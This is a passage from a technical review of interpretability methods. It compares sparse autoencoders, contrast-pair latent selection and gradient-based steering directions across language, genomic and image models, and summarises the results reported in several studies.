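- occupations translated between English and either French or German

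The other four use longer texts, on truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal, and the gender and profession of people in short biographies. The baselines were a public SAE, three kinds of SAE trained on the same datasets, and a linear probe. For Gemma, the MCCs were:

| Dataset | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
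| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| French and German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE beat the ordinary SAEs on all eight datasets, but several of these comparisons provide little evidence about identifiability. The language, gender and truthfulness datasets each have only one varying concept, so there is no second concept to mix it with. The score for biographies varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

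The most impressive result, on the French and German dataset, didn't carry over to Pythia, where the SSAE scored 0.71 and the public SAE 0.70, though the SAEs trained on the small dataset scored only 0.52–0.55. On sycophancy in Pythia, the SSAE did worse than all four ordinary SAEs. A researcher with labels is still better off using the probe for the longer texts, because it scored higher than the SSAE on every such dataset in both models.

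The dataset with gender and language has the same three-way split as the example above. All four printed pairs that change both match a French masculine word with an English feminine one, as in "Duc" and "Duchess". If the shifts had a fixed size, true and mixed latents could tie in the same way here. The good score suggests that real word pairs vary enough for the method to work, or that training found the right latents even though nothing guaranteed it would.

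Joshi and colleagues also tested the effect of using the wrong number of latents. With one latent per varying concept, the MCC was about 0.99 on the four word datasets and 0.93 on truthfulness. With more latents, the MCC dropped to between 0.69 and 0.76, but steering became more accurate. A higher MCC therefore doesn't always mean better steering, although the two mostly rose together across methods.

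Steering accuracy here is the cosine similarity between the steered activation and the activation of the target word. The SSAE had a clear advantage on the two datasets with two varying concepts. Its English-to-French direction, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where directions from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

To test how steering changes the text Gemma writes, they trained an SSAE on the biographies, chose the latent that correlated most with gender, and steered with it. They needed labels only to choose the latent. For one prompt, "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to", all three continuations were about a man without steering. At strength 1, one was about a woman, and at strength 2 all three were. At strength 5, one continuation switched back to a man and another began in Japanese. The public SAE needed stronger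 steering to produce feminine pronouns.

Joshi and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence for their theory and don't claim that SSAEs are better than SAEs in general.

### A test with known, correlated concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested SSAEs on a much larger dataset, alongside probes and several kinds of ordinary SAE. The test isn't fully independent, because Shruti Joshi and Dhanya Sridhar worked on both papers. An artificial grammar generated about 382,000 training sentences with labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. By changing the mix of sentences, Mueller and colleagues could set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain anywhere from 0 to 1. They used the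 same two models as Joshi and colleagues.

The SSAEs were trained on random pairs of sentences. If each concept's values are equally common and the concepts are independent, the two sentences in a pair differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts on average, so these shifts aren't very sparse. The SSAEs used the final layer, which is recommended on theoretical grounds, and the other SAEs used a middle layer, where they had done better in pilot tests.

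Probes recovered the concepts best until the correlation reached about 0.9, then got much worse. Among the methods without labels, SSAEs and TopK SAEs did best. For Pythia but not Gemma, SSAEs also beat a public SAE trained on ordinary text.

The MCC of the SSAEs stayed about the same even at a correlation of 1. The theory doesn't predict this, although Mueller and colleagues write that it does. If positive sentiment and science always occur together, they also always change together, which violates the variety assumption. Mueller and colleagues concede in a footnote that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. The MCC isn't very sensitive to this problem because it averages over the values of all four concepts, and "science" and "positive" together make up only about 15% of it. The stable score is therefore weak evidence that the SSAEs still separated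 the two.

Further measurements showed that most latents responded to only one concept, but the information about each concept was spread over many latents. Probes typically improved little beyond about ten latents. We might therefore expect steering with one latent to have too little effect on its concept, but not to affect other concepts.

Instead, steering often changed other concepts too. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues took the latent that correlated with it most, set it to five times its usual maximum, and measured the change in every concept with probes at the final layer. Their *selectivity* score divides the intended change by the sum of the changes in the other concepts. The averages for weak (0.1) and strong (0.9) correlation were:

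| Method | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.36 means that the unintended changes add up to nearly three times the intended one. But that sum covers seven to nine other values, so each unintended change is on average only about a third as large as the intended one. Some individual latents did much better, and the most selective SSAE latent in Pythia scored 1.29. However, TopK SAEs, which have no comparable guarantee, were more selective on average in all four settings. This is evidence against the idea that an identifiability proof leads to more selective steering in practice, although the comparison is imperfect because the layers differed.

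The selected latents may be the wrong ones to steer with. Earlier research found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with latents chosen for their effect on the final probes. These latents produced larger changes but were slightly less selective.

Steering with two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). This is unsurprising for the SSAEs, because the steering and the probes both use the final layer, and a linear probe's output for a sum is the sum of its outputs. For the other SAEs, it shows that the later layers largely preserve additivity. But additive effects don't show that each latent controls only one concept. If one latent changes tense by 1 and sentiment by 0.5, and another changes tense by 0.5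 and sentiment by 1, using both changes each concept by exactly 1.5, even though each latent affects both concepts.

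## Using contrast pairs to select and label sparse latents

Training an autoencoder on difference vectors requires a new dataset and a new model. If a suitable SAE already exists, we can use contrast pairs to find latents in it that respond to a property, without retraining it. As Mayne and colleagues advise, we run each text through the SAE separately and then subtract the latent activations.

### Ranking latents by contrast

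Suppose we want to find latents for the past tense. The search has four steps:

1. Run both sentences of each pair through the model and the SAE, and record the value of every latent.
2. For each latent, subtract its average over the present-tense sentences from its average over the past-tense ones.
3. Rank the latents by this difference, perhaps after dividing it by how much the latent varies.
4. Check the top latents on sentences that played no part in the ranking.

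A latent has a separate value at every token, so we also need to combine these values into one number per sentence. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) average the latent's values over all the tokens. They advise against averaging the activations before encoding them with the SAE, because SAEs are trained on single-token activations and an average is unlike those inputs.

Ranking by the mean difference favours latents that take large values in general. *Cohen's d* corrects for this by dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation:

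$$d = \frac{\bar z_+ - \bar z_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $\bar z_+$ and $\bar z_-$ are the latent's averages over the two groups and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are its variances. Here are three latents on four pairs:

| Latent | Past tense | Present tense | Mean difference | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | 0.63 |
| C | 11, 21, 31, 41 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1 | 0.09 |

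Latent A has averages of 4 and 1 and a variance of 1 in each group, so $d = 3/\sqrt{(1+1)/2} = 3$. Latent B has averages of 10 and 5 and variances of 100 and 25, so $d = 5/\sqrt{62.5} \approx 0.63$. A is the better detector, although B ranks first by mean difference. Every past-tense value of A is higher than every present-tense value, while B does not activate on half the past-tense sentences.

Latent C rises by exactly 1 in every pair, so tense clearly affects it. Its Cohen's $d$ is low because $d$ ignores the pairing and C varies much more for other reasons. This variation makes C a poor way to recognise the past tense in new text, as the low $d$ suggests. To find out whether tense affects a latent at all, we should look at the differences within pairs.

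### Latents that pass by chance

SAEs have so many latents that some will seem related to any property by chance. If we test 65,536 latents and accept those with a p-value below 0.001, we should expect about 66 to pass even if none is related to tense. Ranking the latents without a significance test is no safer, because one will always come first even if all are irrelevant. With 50 unrelated sentences in each group, $d$ has a standard error of about 0.2 for an irrelevant latent. The best of 65,536 such latents would typically reach a $d$ of about 0.85 (if the values are roughly normal), which textbooks call a large effect.

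One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.001/65,536, or about 0.000000015. Another is to repeat the test on new data. Each of the 66 latents that passed by chance has a one-in-a-thousand probability of passing again, so we'd expect about 0.07 of them to pass both tests.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used the correction in a study of diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in all positions over many steps. They trained SAEs with 12,000–16,000 latents per layer on four such models, ranging from 124 million to 8 billion parameters. To find latents for topic, they compared sports news with business news; for sentiment, positive with negative film reviews; and for style, formal with informal text. They ranked the latents by Cohen's d and kept the top 50 in each direction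 at each layer, provided they passed a rank-based test at a corrected threshold of 0.01.

In all four models, $d$ was two to three times as large for topic latents as for sentiment latents. Zhou and colleagues also estimated how many latents represent a property, using $(\sum d)^2/\sum d^2$. This is 1 if one latent accounts for the whole contrast and 10 if ten latents contribute equally. Two of the models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same architecture and training data but different training objectives. By this estimate, SEDD used 2.6 times as many latents for sentiment as MDLM did, so the top latent alone would summarize sentiment less well in SEDD.

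Correcting for chance doesn't rule out differences that are real but irrelevant. Sports and business articles also differ in the names and numbers they contain and in sentence length. Given enough articles, a latent for team names will pass any threshold we set, and it will pass again on new articles from the same source.

### Pairs from several domains

Harel-Canada and Sahai tried to screen out such latents. They wanted to watermark text by steering its grammar, which required latents for constructions such as the passive voice in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They assembled 46,579 sentence pairs for 104 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair share a meaning and differ in one construction, and the pairs come from finance, biology, sports, fiction and news. Each latent's score is the product of three numbers:

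- the size of its mean difference
- its *purity*, the share of pairs in which it is more active for the sentence with the construction
- its *consistency*, the average of its differences in the five domains divided by their standard deviation

Suppose one latent has differences of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 in the five domains, and another has 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Both have a mean difference of 2, but the first has a consistency of 3.2 and the second only 0.5. The second probably responds to something specific to one domain's pairs. About 2–4% of the candidates passed the combined filter.

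Harel-Canada and Sahai ranked latents separately for each phenomenon. Pooling all the pairs would have reduced the difference for a latent that responds only to the passive voice to about 1/104 of its true value. But for many constructions in the 9-billion-parameter model, no single latent was enough, and 5–15 latents each weakly distinguished the two sentences in a pair. They therefore combined latents into directions by applying a method related to PCA to the differences between the latents' values.

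### The search used with Evo 2

People usually interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most. This doesn't work for a model of DNA, because even an experienced biologist can't see what two strings of bases have in common by reading them. But biologists have annotated many genomes, so a researcher can start with a concept from the annotations and look for latents that match it.

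*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, and an SAE with 32,768 latents trained on one layer of the model's 7-billion-parameter version. In its basic form, the paper's *contrastive feature search* takes a stretch of annotated DNA, averages each latent over the positions where a concept applies, and subtracts that latent's average over the other positions. Latents for, say, bacterial DNA in general are active in both sets of positions, so their averages cancel.

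To find a latent for prophages (viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome), they used 100,000-base sequences from 100 genomes. Each sequence was centred on a prophage and included the surrounding bacterial DNA. They selected latent 19746, which had the largest mean difference. It was also active on some DNA that the annotations didn't mark as viral, including *CRISPR spacers*, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep between repeated sequences as a record of past infections.

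The researchers then made contrast pairs by editing this DNA. The latent stayed active when they scrambled the spacers. Replacing every repeat with the same scrambled sequence removed the activation at the first two spacers, and using a different scrambled sequence for each repeat destroyed the pattern. So the latent responds to a spacer's position among repeats rather than to the viral DNA in it. The name "prophage latent" is therefore useful but doesn't fully describe what activates the latent.

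Two other searches changed how they scored the latents. For exons (roughly, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it makes a protein) and similar elements, they added up

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3),$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's value at base $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 inside the element and 0 outside. Activity inside counts once, and activity outside counts three times as a penalty. A latent with a total of 10 inside and 2 outside scores 4, while one with 30 inside and 12 outside scores −6, even though it is three times as active where it should be.

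To find latents that respond to harmful mutations, the researchers paired human genes with copies containing an artificial mutation. They listed the 20 latents that responded most to each type of mutation. They kept the latents that were on the lists for both frameshifts and premature stops, which usually ruin the protein, and removed any that were also on a list for milder mutations, leaving three. This filtering excludes latents that merely detect a change in the gene, which a single contrast between mutated and normal genes could not exclude. The researchers used 100 genes to select a latent and tested it on separate sets of 100 and 500 genes.

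Other researchers have since tested the prophage latent. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, reports that the latent responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes, but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. The latent's average Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier built on Evo 2. That is good for one latent that nobody trained for the task, but because results varied between genomes, a clean example from one may not show how well the latent works in others.

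*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared Evo 2's latents with annotations of the human genome. The latents matched 42 of 55 concepts better than the model's raw activations did. The F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct, was above 0.7 for 26 of those 42, or fewer than half of the 55 concepts. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* searched a protein model's latents in the same way, comparing them inside and outside the parts of proteins that bind RNA.

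### Selection by effect on the output

All these rankings find latents that respond to a property of the input, but the model may barely use those latents. To find latents that matter for the model's behavior, we can rank them by their estimated effect on its output, as Marks and colleagues did in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024).

Take the pair "The key" and "The keys". The model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are", so we measure the output with a difference in scores, $m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. For each latent $z_i$, the estimated effect is

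$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\left(z_i^{\text{keys}} - z_i^{\text{key}}\right).$$

The gradient is how fast $m$ rises as we increase the latent, calculated on "The key". The bracket is how much the latent changes between the two inputs. With invented numbers:

| Latent | "The key" | "The keys" | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks and doors | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Words ending in "s" | 0 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
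| Plural subject | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The latent for locks and doors is the most active on both inputs, but it doesn't change between them, so it can't explain why the outputs differ. The latent for words ending in "s" changes the most and would rank first by mean difference, but the later layers hardly use it to predict the verb. The plural-subject latent has the largest effect despite being the least active, because small changes in it strongly affect the verb.

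Measuring the effects exactly would require running the model once for every latent, changing one at a time. The gradients for all the latents come from a single backward pass, so the estimate takes much less compute. But it treats $m$ as linear in each latent, and it can be badly wrong when $m$ is not. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with a latent until the latent reaches 2 and is flat after that. If the latent falls from 4 to 0, $m$ drops by 2, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Marks and colleagues also used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 0 for half of the way and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −4 gives the correct −2.

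The choice of output also limits what the method can find. A latent that distinguishes "key" from "keys" but affects only a pronoun three sentences later has no effect on "is" versus "are". A large effect in one pair doesn't show that the latent steers well in general, so steering has to be tested separately.

### Labelling a unit by contrast

Once we have a latent, we can use contrast to describe it. In the usual automated method, a language model reads the inputs that activate the latent most and writes a short label. But these inputs tend to share more than one thing. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) gives the example of a unit in an image model that responds to cartons. Photographs of cartons often have cats in them, so the language model might label the unit "cat".

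One method takes the images that most activate a unit and pairs each with the most similar image, according to the image-and-text model CLIP, among those where the unit's activation is below its average. If the top images show cats in cartons, the matches may show cats elsewhere. A vision-language model then receives both sets and describes what is present only in the top images. The unit's activations determine these pairs, and the researcher uses them to identify the property, whereas with ordinary contrast pairs the researcher chooses the property first and then looks for a unit.

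For 200 SAE latents with three labels each, this raised the number of different labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. The new labels also predicted the latents' activations significantly better with all but one of the vision-language models that Bouanani and colleagues tried. The largest improvement was just over 18%.

They use the same idea to choose the best label from a list. CLIP represents images and labels as vectors of length one in the same space. If $p$ is the vector of a top image and $n$ that of its match, they subtract part of what the two share:

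$$v = p - \gamma\,(p\cdot n)\,n.$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose the coordinates stand for carton and cat, with $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $n = (0, 1)$. Without subtraction, "cat" fits the image better than "carton" (0.8 versus 0.6). The vector becomes (0.6, 0) with $\gamma = 1$ and (0.6, 0.4) with $\gamma = 0.5$, so "carton" fits better in both cases.

To test the labels, they generated images from each one and measured how strongly the unit responded, as a share of its maximum. For one set of SAE latents, the average response rose from 50% with *SemanticLens*, the method they extended, to 57% with full subtraction. For units in the image classifier ResNet-101, the rise from 35% to 37% was within the margin of error. A rival method that accounts for the unit's whole range of activations gave labels that correlated better with activations on real images.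 So the contrastive labels seem best at describing what activates a unit strongly.

Subtraction can also remove information needed to choose the right label. One latent responded to elephants, and its matches showed other animals in similar surroundings. Full subtraction removed so much of what elephants share with other animals that the method chose the label "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

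The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, which the model represents very similarly. The top images and their matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction leaves a vector only about 0.28 long. With a basic list of eight diagnoses, the correlation between labels and activations was 0.12 with full subtraction and 0.18 with none. The best score overall, 0.25, came from half subtraction and a list that included contrastively generated labels, but the runner-up scored 0.23 and there were only 64 latents. Good matches are hard to choose because they have to share an image's irrelevant features but lack the property that activates the latent, which isn't known in advance.

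### Labels across languages, scripts and wording

A label can fit the examples it was based on and still fail on other inputs. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this using Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a sentence from one alphabet to the other changes every letter but not the words or their meaning, so the two versions make an unusually clean contrast pair.

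The dataset has 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a paraphrase of each. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. Karne recorded which of 16,384 latents were active at the last token in each layer of the language model Gemma 3 27B. He then measured the overlap between two texts, which is the number of latents active for both divided by the number active for either. The averages were:

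| What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| All three (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All three and the meaning | 0.13 |

The overlap of 0.39 for texts that share only their meaning suggests that many latents respond to meaning and not just to particular words. To test the labels, Karne selected latents that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels in the public directory Neuronpedia described content, such as "political leaders". If the label is right, the latent should also be active for other versions of the sentence. The share of cases where it wasn't active, in per cent, was:

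| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Part of this gap comes from the selection, because Karne chose latents that were already active for an English and a Russian version of the same sentence, so he treats the gap as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. At the same layer, the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms of text most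 common in the model's training data. The order of the results fits this, but he didn't test it directly.

Some of the misses may not be failures of the label. Karne only looked at the last token, so a latent for athletes would count as missing even if it had been active at the skier's name. In the Cyrillic version, a related latent may also have been active instead. When he dropped the requirement that labels describe content, the results hardly changed, so the instability seems to affect the latents in general. Still, someone who uses an "Olympic athletes" latent to monitor a model relies on that latent being active, and the label doesn't indicate that it may be inactive on Cyrillic text. Karne proposes labelling latents from examples in several languages, or flagging those that respond inconsistently to translations, but hasn't yet tried either.

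## Tests of contrast directions against sparse latents

We can monitor or change a property with either a contrast direction or a suitable SAE latent. Studies that compare them use two kinds of test. *Detection* tests check whether a direction's reading distinguishes text with the property from text without it. *Intervention* tests check whether moving activations along the direction changes what the model does. A direction can pass one and fail the other. In the invented example of "The key" and "The keys", the latent for words ending in "s" detected the plural, but changing it hardly affected the verb.

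### AxBench and two replies

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well SAEs and simpler methods, including the mean difference, detect and steer concepts. A language model writes the examples. Some are ordinary answers to instructions, and others must include a given concept, if possible without copying words from its definition. A language model also judges the steered text. The SAEs steered worse than the simpler methods, and methods that detected a concept well didn't necessarily steer well.

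In reply, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features* (2025) that the problem was the choice of latents, and that SAEs steer well if we choose latents by their effect on the output.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. When a supervised procedure selected and labelled the latents, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. Latents selected using only the parts of the procedure that interpret latents still had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels. This suggests that choosing latents by what they respond to can work if the selection is careful enough. They also found that steering may not require very sparse SAEs. But their procedure uses labels, so the result doesn't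 show that an SAE steers well without supervision.

### Three signals and two estimators

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared several kinds of contrast with each other and with public SAEs. They used ten language models, from Pythia-70M to the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, and 15 tasks. In each task the model has to predict a word that reveals the property:

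- **Meaning.** Gender, emotion, race and religion, as in a sentence about Carl that continues with "he".
- **Facts about cities.** The continent, country or language of a city, as in "St. Petersburg is in Russia. Johnstown is in", which should continue with "United States".
- **Language.** Whether a sentence is English, French or German.
- **Grammar.** The number and person of a pronoun.
- **Simple algorithms.** Five tasks such as "key5 = white; k20 = green; key5 =", where the answer is "white".

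Each contrast has one context and two possible next words, such as "she" and "he". Drechsel and Herbold computed three signals from each contrast. The first is the activation at the word itself, as in CAA. The second is the *activation gradient*, which measures how the model's loss on the word would change if we changed the activation just before it. The third is the *parameter gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if we changed the model's weights.

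They turned each signal into a direction in two ways. One is to average the differences between the two words. The other is to train a tiny encoder and decoder with a single latent,

$$z = \tanh(w_e\cdot S + b_e), \qquad \hat D = b_d + w_d z,$$

where $S$ is the signal for one word and $\hat D$ is the predicted difference between the two words' signals. This resembles an SAE with one latent, except that it learns to predict a contrast instead of rebuilding its input. The combinations give six methods:

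| Signal | Average difference | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | CAA | ACTIEND |
| Activation gradient | CAGA | AGIEND |
| Parameter gradient | CGA | GRADIEND |

CAA and GRADIEND already existed, and the other four are new. The first two rows give directions to add to activations while the model runs, and the last row gives directions to add to the weights, which edits the model permanently.

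The activation-gradient contrast has a simple meaning. The loss for a word is minus its log probability, so the difference between the two gradients is

$$\nabla_h\left[-\log P(\text{she})\right] - \nabla_h\left[-\log P(\text{he})\right] = -\nabla_h \log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}.$$

A small step in this direction or its opposite, depending on the sign, raises the odds of "she" over "he" fastest. For a single direction used across many contexts, the average gradient raises the average log odds fastest. At the model's final activation, the gradient is the output vector for "she" minus the output vector for "he", the same subtraction that Park and colleagues used to read a concept.

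The gradient methods therefore learn from something very close to what the intervention test measures. CAA uses only the difference between the activations at "she" and "he", without information about how later layers use that difference. It also has to compare activations at the pronoun, because the activations before it are identical for both words. But steering has to act before the model produces the pronoun, and a direction for "the current word is *she*" may not be the best direction for "the next word should be *she*".

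### How the study scores a direction

Drechsel and Herbold's detection score is the lowest of up to four numbers. Two are AUROCs, which give the probability that a random example of the target class gets a higher reading than a random example from another group. One AUROC compares the target class with neutral examples, and the other compares it with the most easily confused rival class. The remaining two numbers are the shares of neutral examples and of rival examples that the direction correctly rejects at fixed cut-offs chosen on separate validation data.

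For the languages task in Gemma 2 2B, the pairwise CGA directions had AUROCs of 0.63 against neutral examples and 0.54 against rivals. They correctly rejected 85% of the neutral examples and 76% of the rivals. The detection score is the minimum, 0.54, so that a direction can't pass by separating French from Italian if it fails to separate French from German.

For intervention, they steer towards the target class and away from it, and measure the change in the probability of the target word:

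$$\text{Int.} = \tfrac12\left(\Delta P^+ + \Delta P^-\right).$$

Here $\Delta P^+$ is how much steering towards the class raises the probability, and $\Delta P^-$ is how much steering away lowers it. For gender in Gemma 2 2B, pairwise CGA raised the probability by 49 percentage points and lowered it by 39, which gives a score of 44.

Steering hard enough in almost any direction would change the probabilities, because the model would break down. Drechsel and Herbold therefore try 31 strengths and accept only those that keep at least 99% of the model's language-modelling score, $1/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. If $L$ is 3 without steering, the score is 0.25, and an accepted strength can raise the loss to at most about 3.04. This excludes general damage but doesn't test for specific side effects. A direction that makes "she" more likely and also changes the topic could still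 get a high score.

### Activations detect better and gradients intervene better

Across all ten models, CAA was the best method for detection and CGA the best for intervention. In a statistical comparison of pairwise directions, CGA, GRADIEND and CAGA were too close to rank on intervention. The encoder and decoder were usually worse at detection than a simple average, and they improved intervention only for activations.

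For a smaller set of five models and eight tasks, Drechsel and Herbold added two supervised methods. One is a logistic probe, whose weights also serve as the steering direction. The other is ReFT-r1, a method from AxBench that learns a steering direction by training it to produce the target text. If we average their published scores over these models and tasks, we get:

| Method | Detection | Intervention (percentage points) |
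|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| CAA | 0.94 | 5.5 |
| CAGA | 0.88 | 12.5 |
| CGA | 0.87 | 14.1 |
| SAE latent | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.56 | 12.5 |

The probe is the best method for detection and the worst for steering, as we might expect from a classifier that gives extra weight to anything that helps separate the classes. ReFT-r1 has the opposite profile. Its detection score may be low because its training objective doesn't explicitly account for rival classes.

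CAGA changed the target probabilities about twice as much as CAA, although both add a vector to the same activations. So we can get much of the benefit of gradients without editing the weights. But the comparison depends on how Drechsel and Herbold chose the layer. For the SAEs and the averaging methods, they chose either one layer or all layers together, whichever gave the best *detection* on validation data, and then used the same choice for steering. The table shows how using the best single layer for detection, instead of all layers, changed the scores:

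| Method | Detection | Intervention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | +0.095 | −2.8 |
| CAGA | +0.207 | +7.2 |
| CGA | +0.143 | +1.3 |
| SAE latent | +0.053 | −2.0 |

Choosing a layer this way helped CAGA's steering and hurt CAA's. When all methods used all layers, CAGA's advantage over CAA largely disappeared. Someone steering with CAA would normally choose the layer where steering works best, as Panickssery and colleagues did, so a factor of two probably overstates the difference in practice. Parameter gradients were still the best for intervention when all layers were used, so the broader finding doesn't depend on how the layer was chosen.

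The results also varied a lot by task. In the languages task, CAA's detection scores were between 0.91 and 0.99 across the five models, but its intervention scores were at most 0.4 points. The target in the intervention test is one particular word in the language, so a direction that made the model write French would still score close to zero if the model chose a different French word.

Drechsel and Herbold also tried a method that combines the two kinds of signal, reading activations but learning its steering direction from parameter gradients. It generally did better than the other encoder-and-decoder methods on both tests but didn't consistently beat the simple averages. They recommend CAA for detection and gradient contrasts for steering. Gradients would also be awkward to use for detection because computing them requires a candidate next word and a backward pass through the model.

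### The scores for sparse autoencoders

The SAE latents had the lowest average intervention score in the full study, 5.0 points, and were worse than CAA at detection. Some models' SAEs had no latent that worked for emotion.

This isn't strong evidence that SAE latents are bad for steering, because the study chose them by what they respond to. It ranked each latent by

$$\bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{others}} - \left|\bar z_{\text{neutral}}\right|,$$

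where each $\bar z$ is the latent's average value on one group of examples. This favours latents that are active on the target class and quiet elsewhere, which is sensible for detection. But Arad and colleagues' objection to AxBench was precisely that a latent's effect on the output should determine whether we steer with it. Drechsel and Herbold cite their paper but don't test that way of choosing latents.

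They tested two other changes. In the first, they selected latents by their values just before the target word instead of at the word. This lowered detection in all ten models but raised the average intervention score from 5.0 to 7.5 points. The improvement was large in Llama 3.1 8B and in a DeepSeek model of the same size, and absent in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. So position explains part of the SAEs' weakness, but the SAEs still scored far below the gradient methods. In the second, they combined up to 128 latents, which made only a modest difference. They weighted all the selected latents equally in the sum, so a weighted combination might have worked better.

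The published SAE scores are also inconsistent. For gender in Gemma 2 2B, the table with the two additional supervised methods gives an intervention score of 28.0 points, while the complete results give 0.4. The CAA scores match across the two tables. The averages above, in which SAE latents and CAA steer about equally well, come from the table with the higher SAE score. The inconsistency does not change the conclusion that gradients intervene better than either, but it makes the order of CAA and the SAEs less certain.

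Other results are more favorable to SAEs. For example, Zhu and colleagues claim that a signed AbsTopK latent steers about as well as a mean difference. The studies used different SAEs, tasks and ways of choosing latents, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### Pairwise and one-sided features

Drechsel and Herbold compare two ways of setting up the contrast on ten of the 15 tasks. A *pairwise* feature contrasts two classes, such as French and German, using examples of both. A *one-sided* feature uses only examples of its target class, such as French, and contrasts the actual word with an alternative from any of the other classes.

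They report that the two mostly perform alike across the ten models, with three exceptions. One-sided features detected clearly better with ACTIEND and AGIEND, and intervened less well with GRADIEND. For the six models with at most four billion parameters, averaging their scores on the ten tasks gives approximately:

| Method | Detection, pairwise | Detection, one-sided | Intervention, pairwise | Intervention, one-sided |
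|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 | 6 |
| ACTIEND | 0.75 | 0.79 | 7 | 8 |
| CAGA | 0.86 | 0.86 | 9 | 10 |
| AGIEND | 0.75 | 0.70 | 6 | 6 |
| CGA | 0.89 | 0.88 | 12 | 12 |
| GRADIEND | 0.84 | 0.77 | 12 | 12 |

The choice hardly matters for the methods that average differences. The results for the exceptions, AGIEND and GRADIEND, are less consistent. In these smaller models, AGIEND was slightly worse at detection with one-sided features, so its overall gain must come from the four larger models. GRADIEND lost more in detection than in intervention in these models, where its intervention loss is too small to show after rounding.

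The practical argument for one-sided features is that there are fewer of them than pairwise contrasts when a property has more than three values. They also work when we have examples of a property but no second class to contrast them with.

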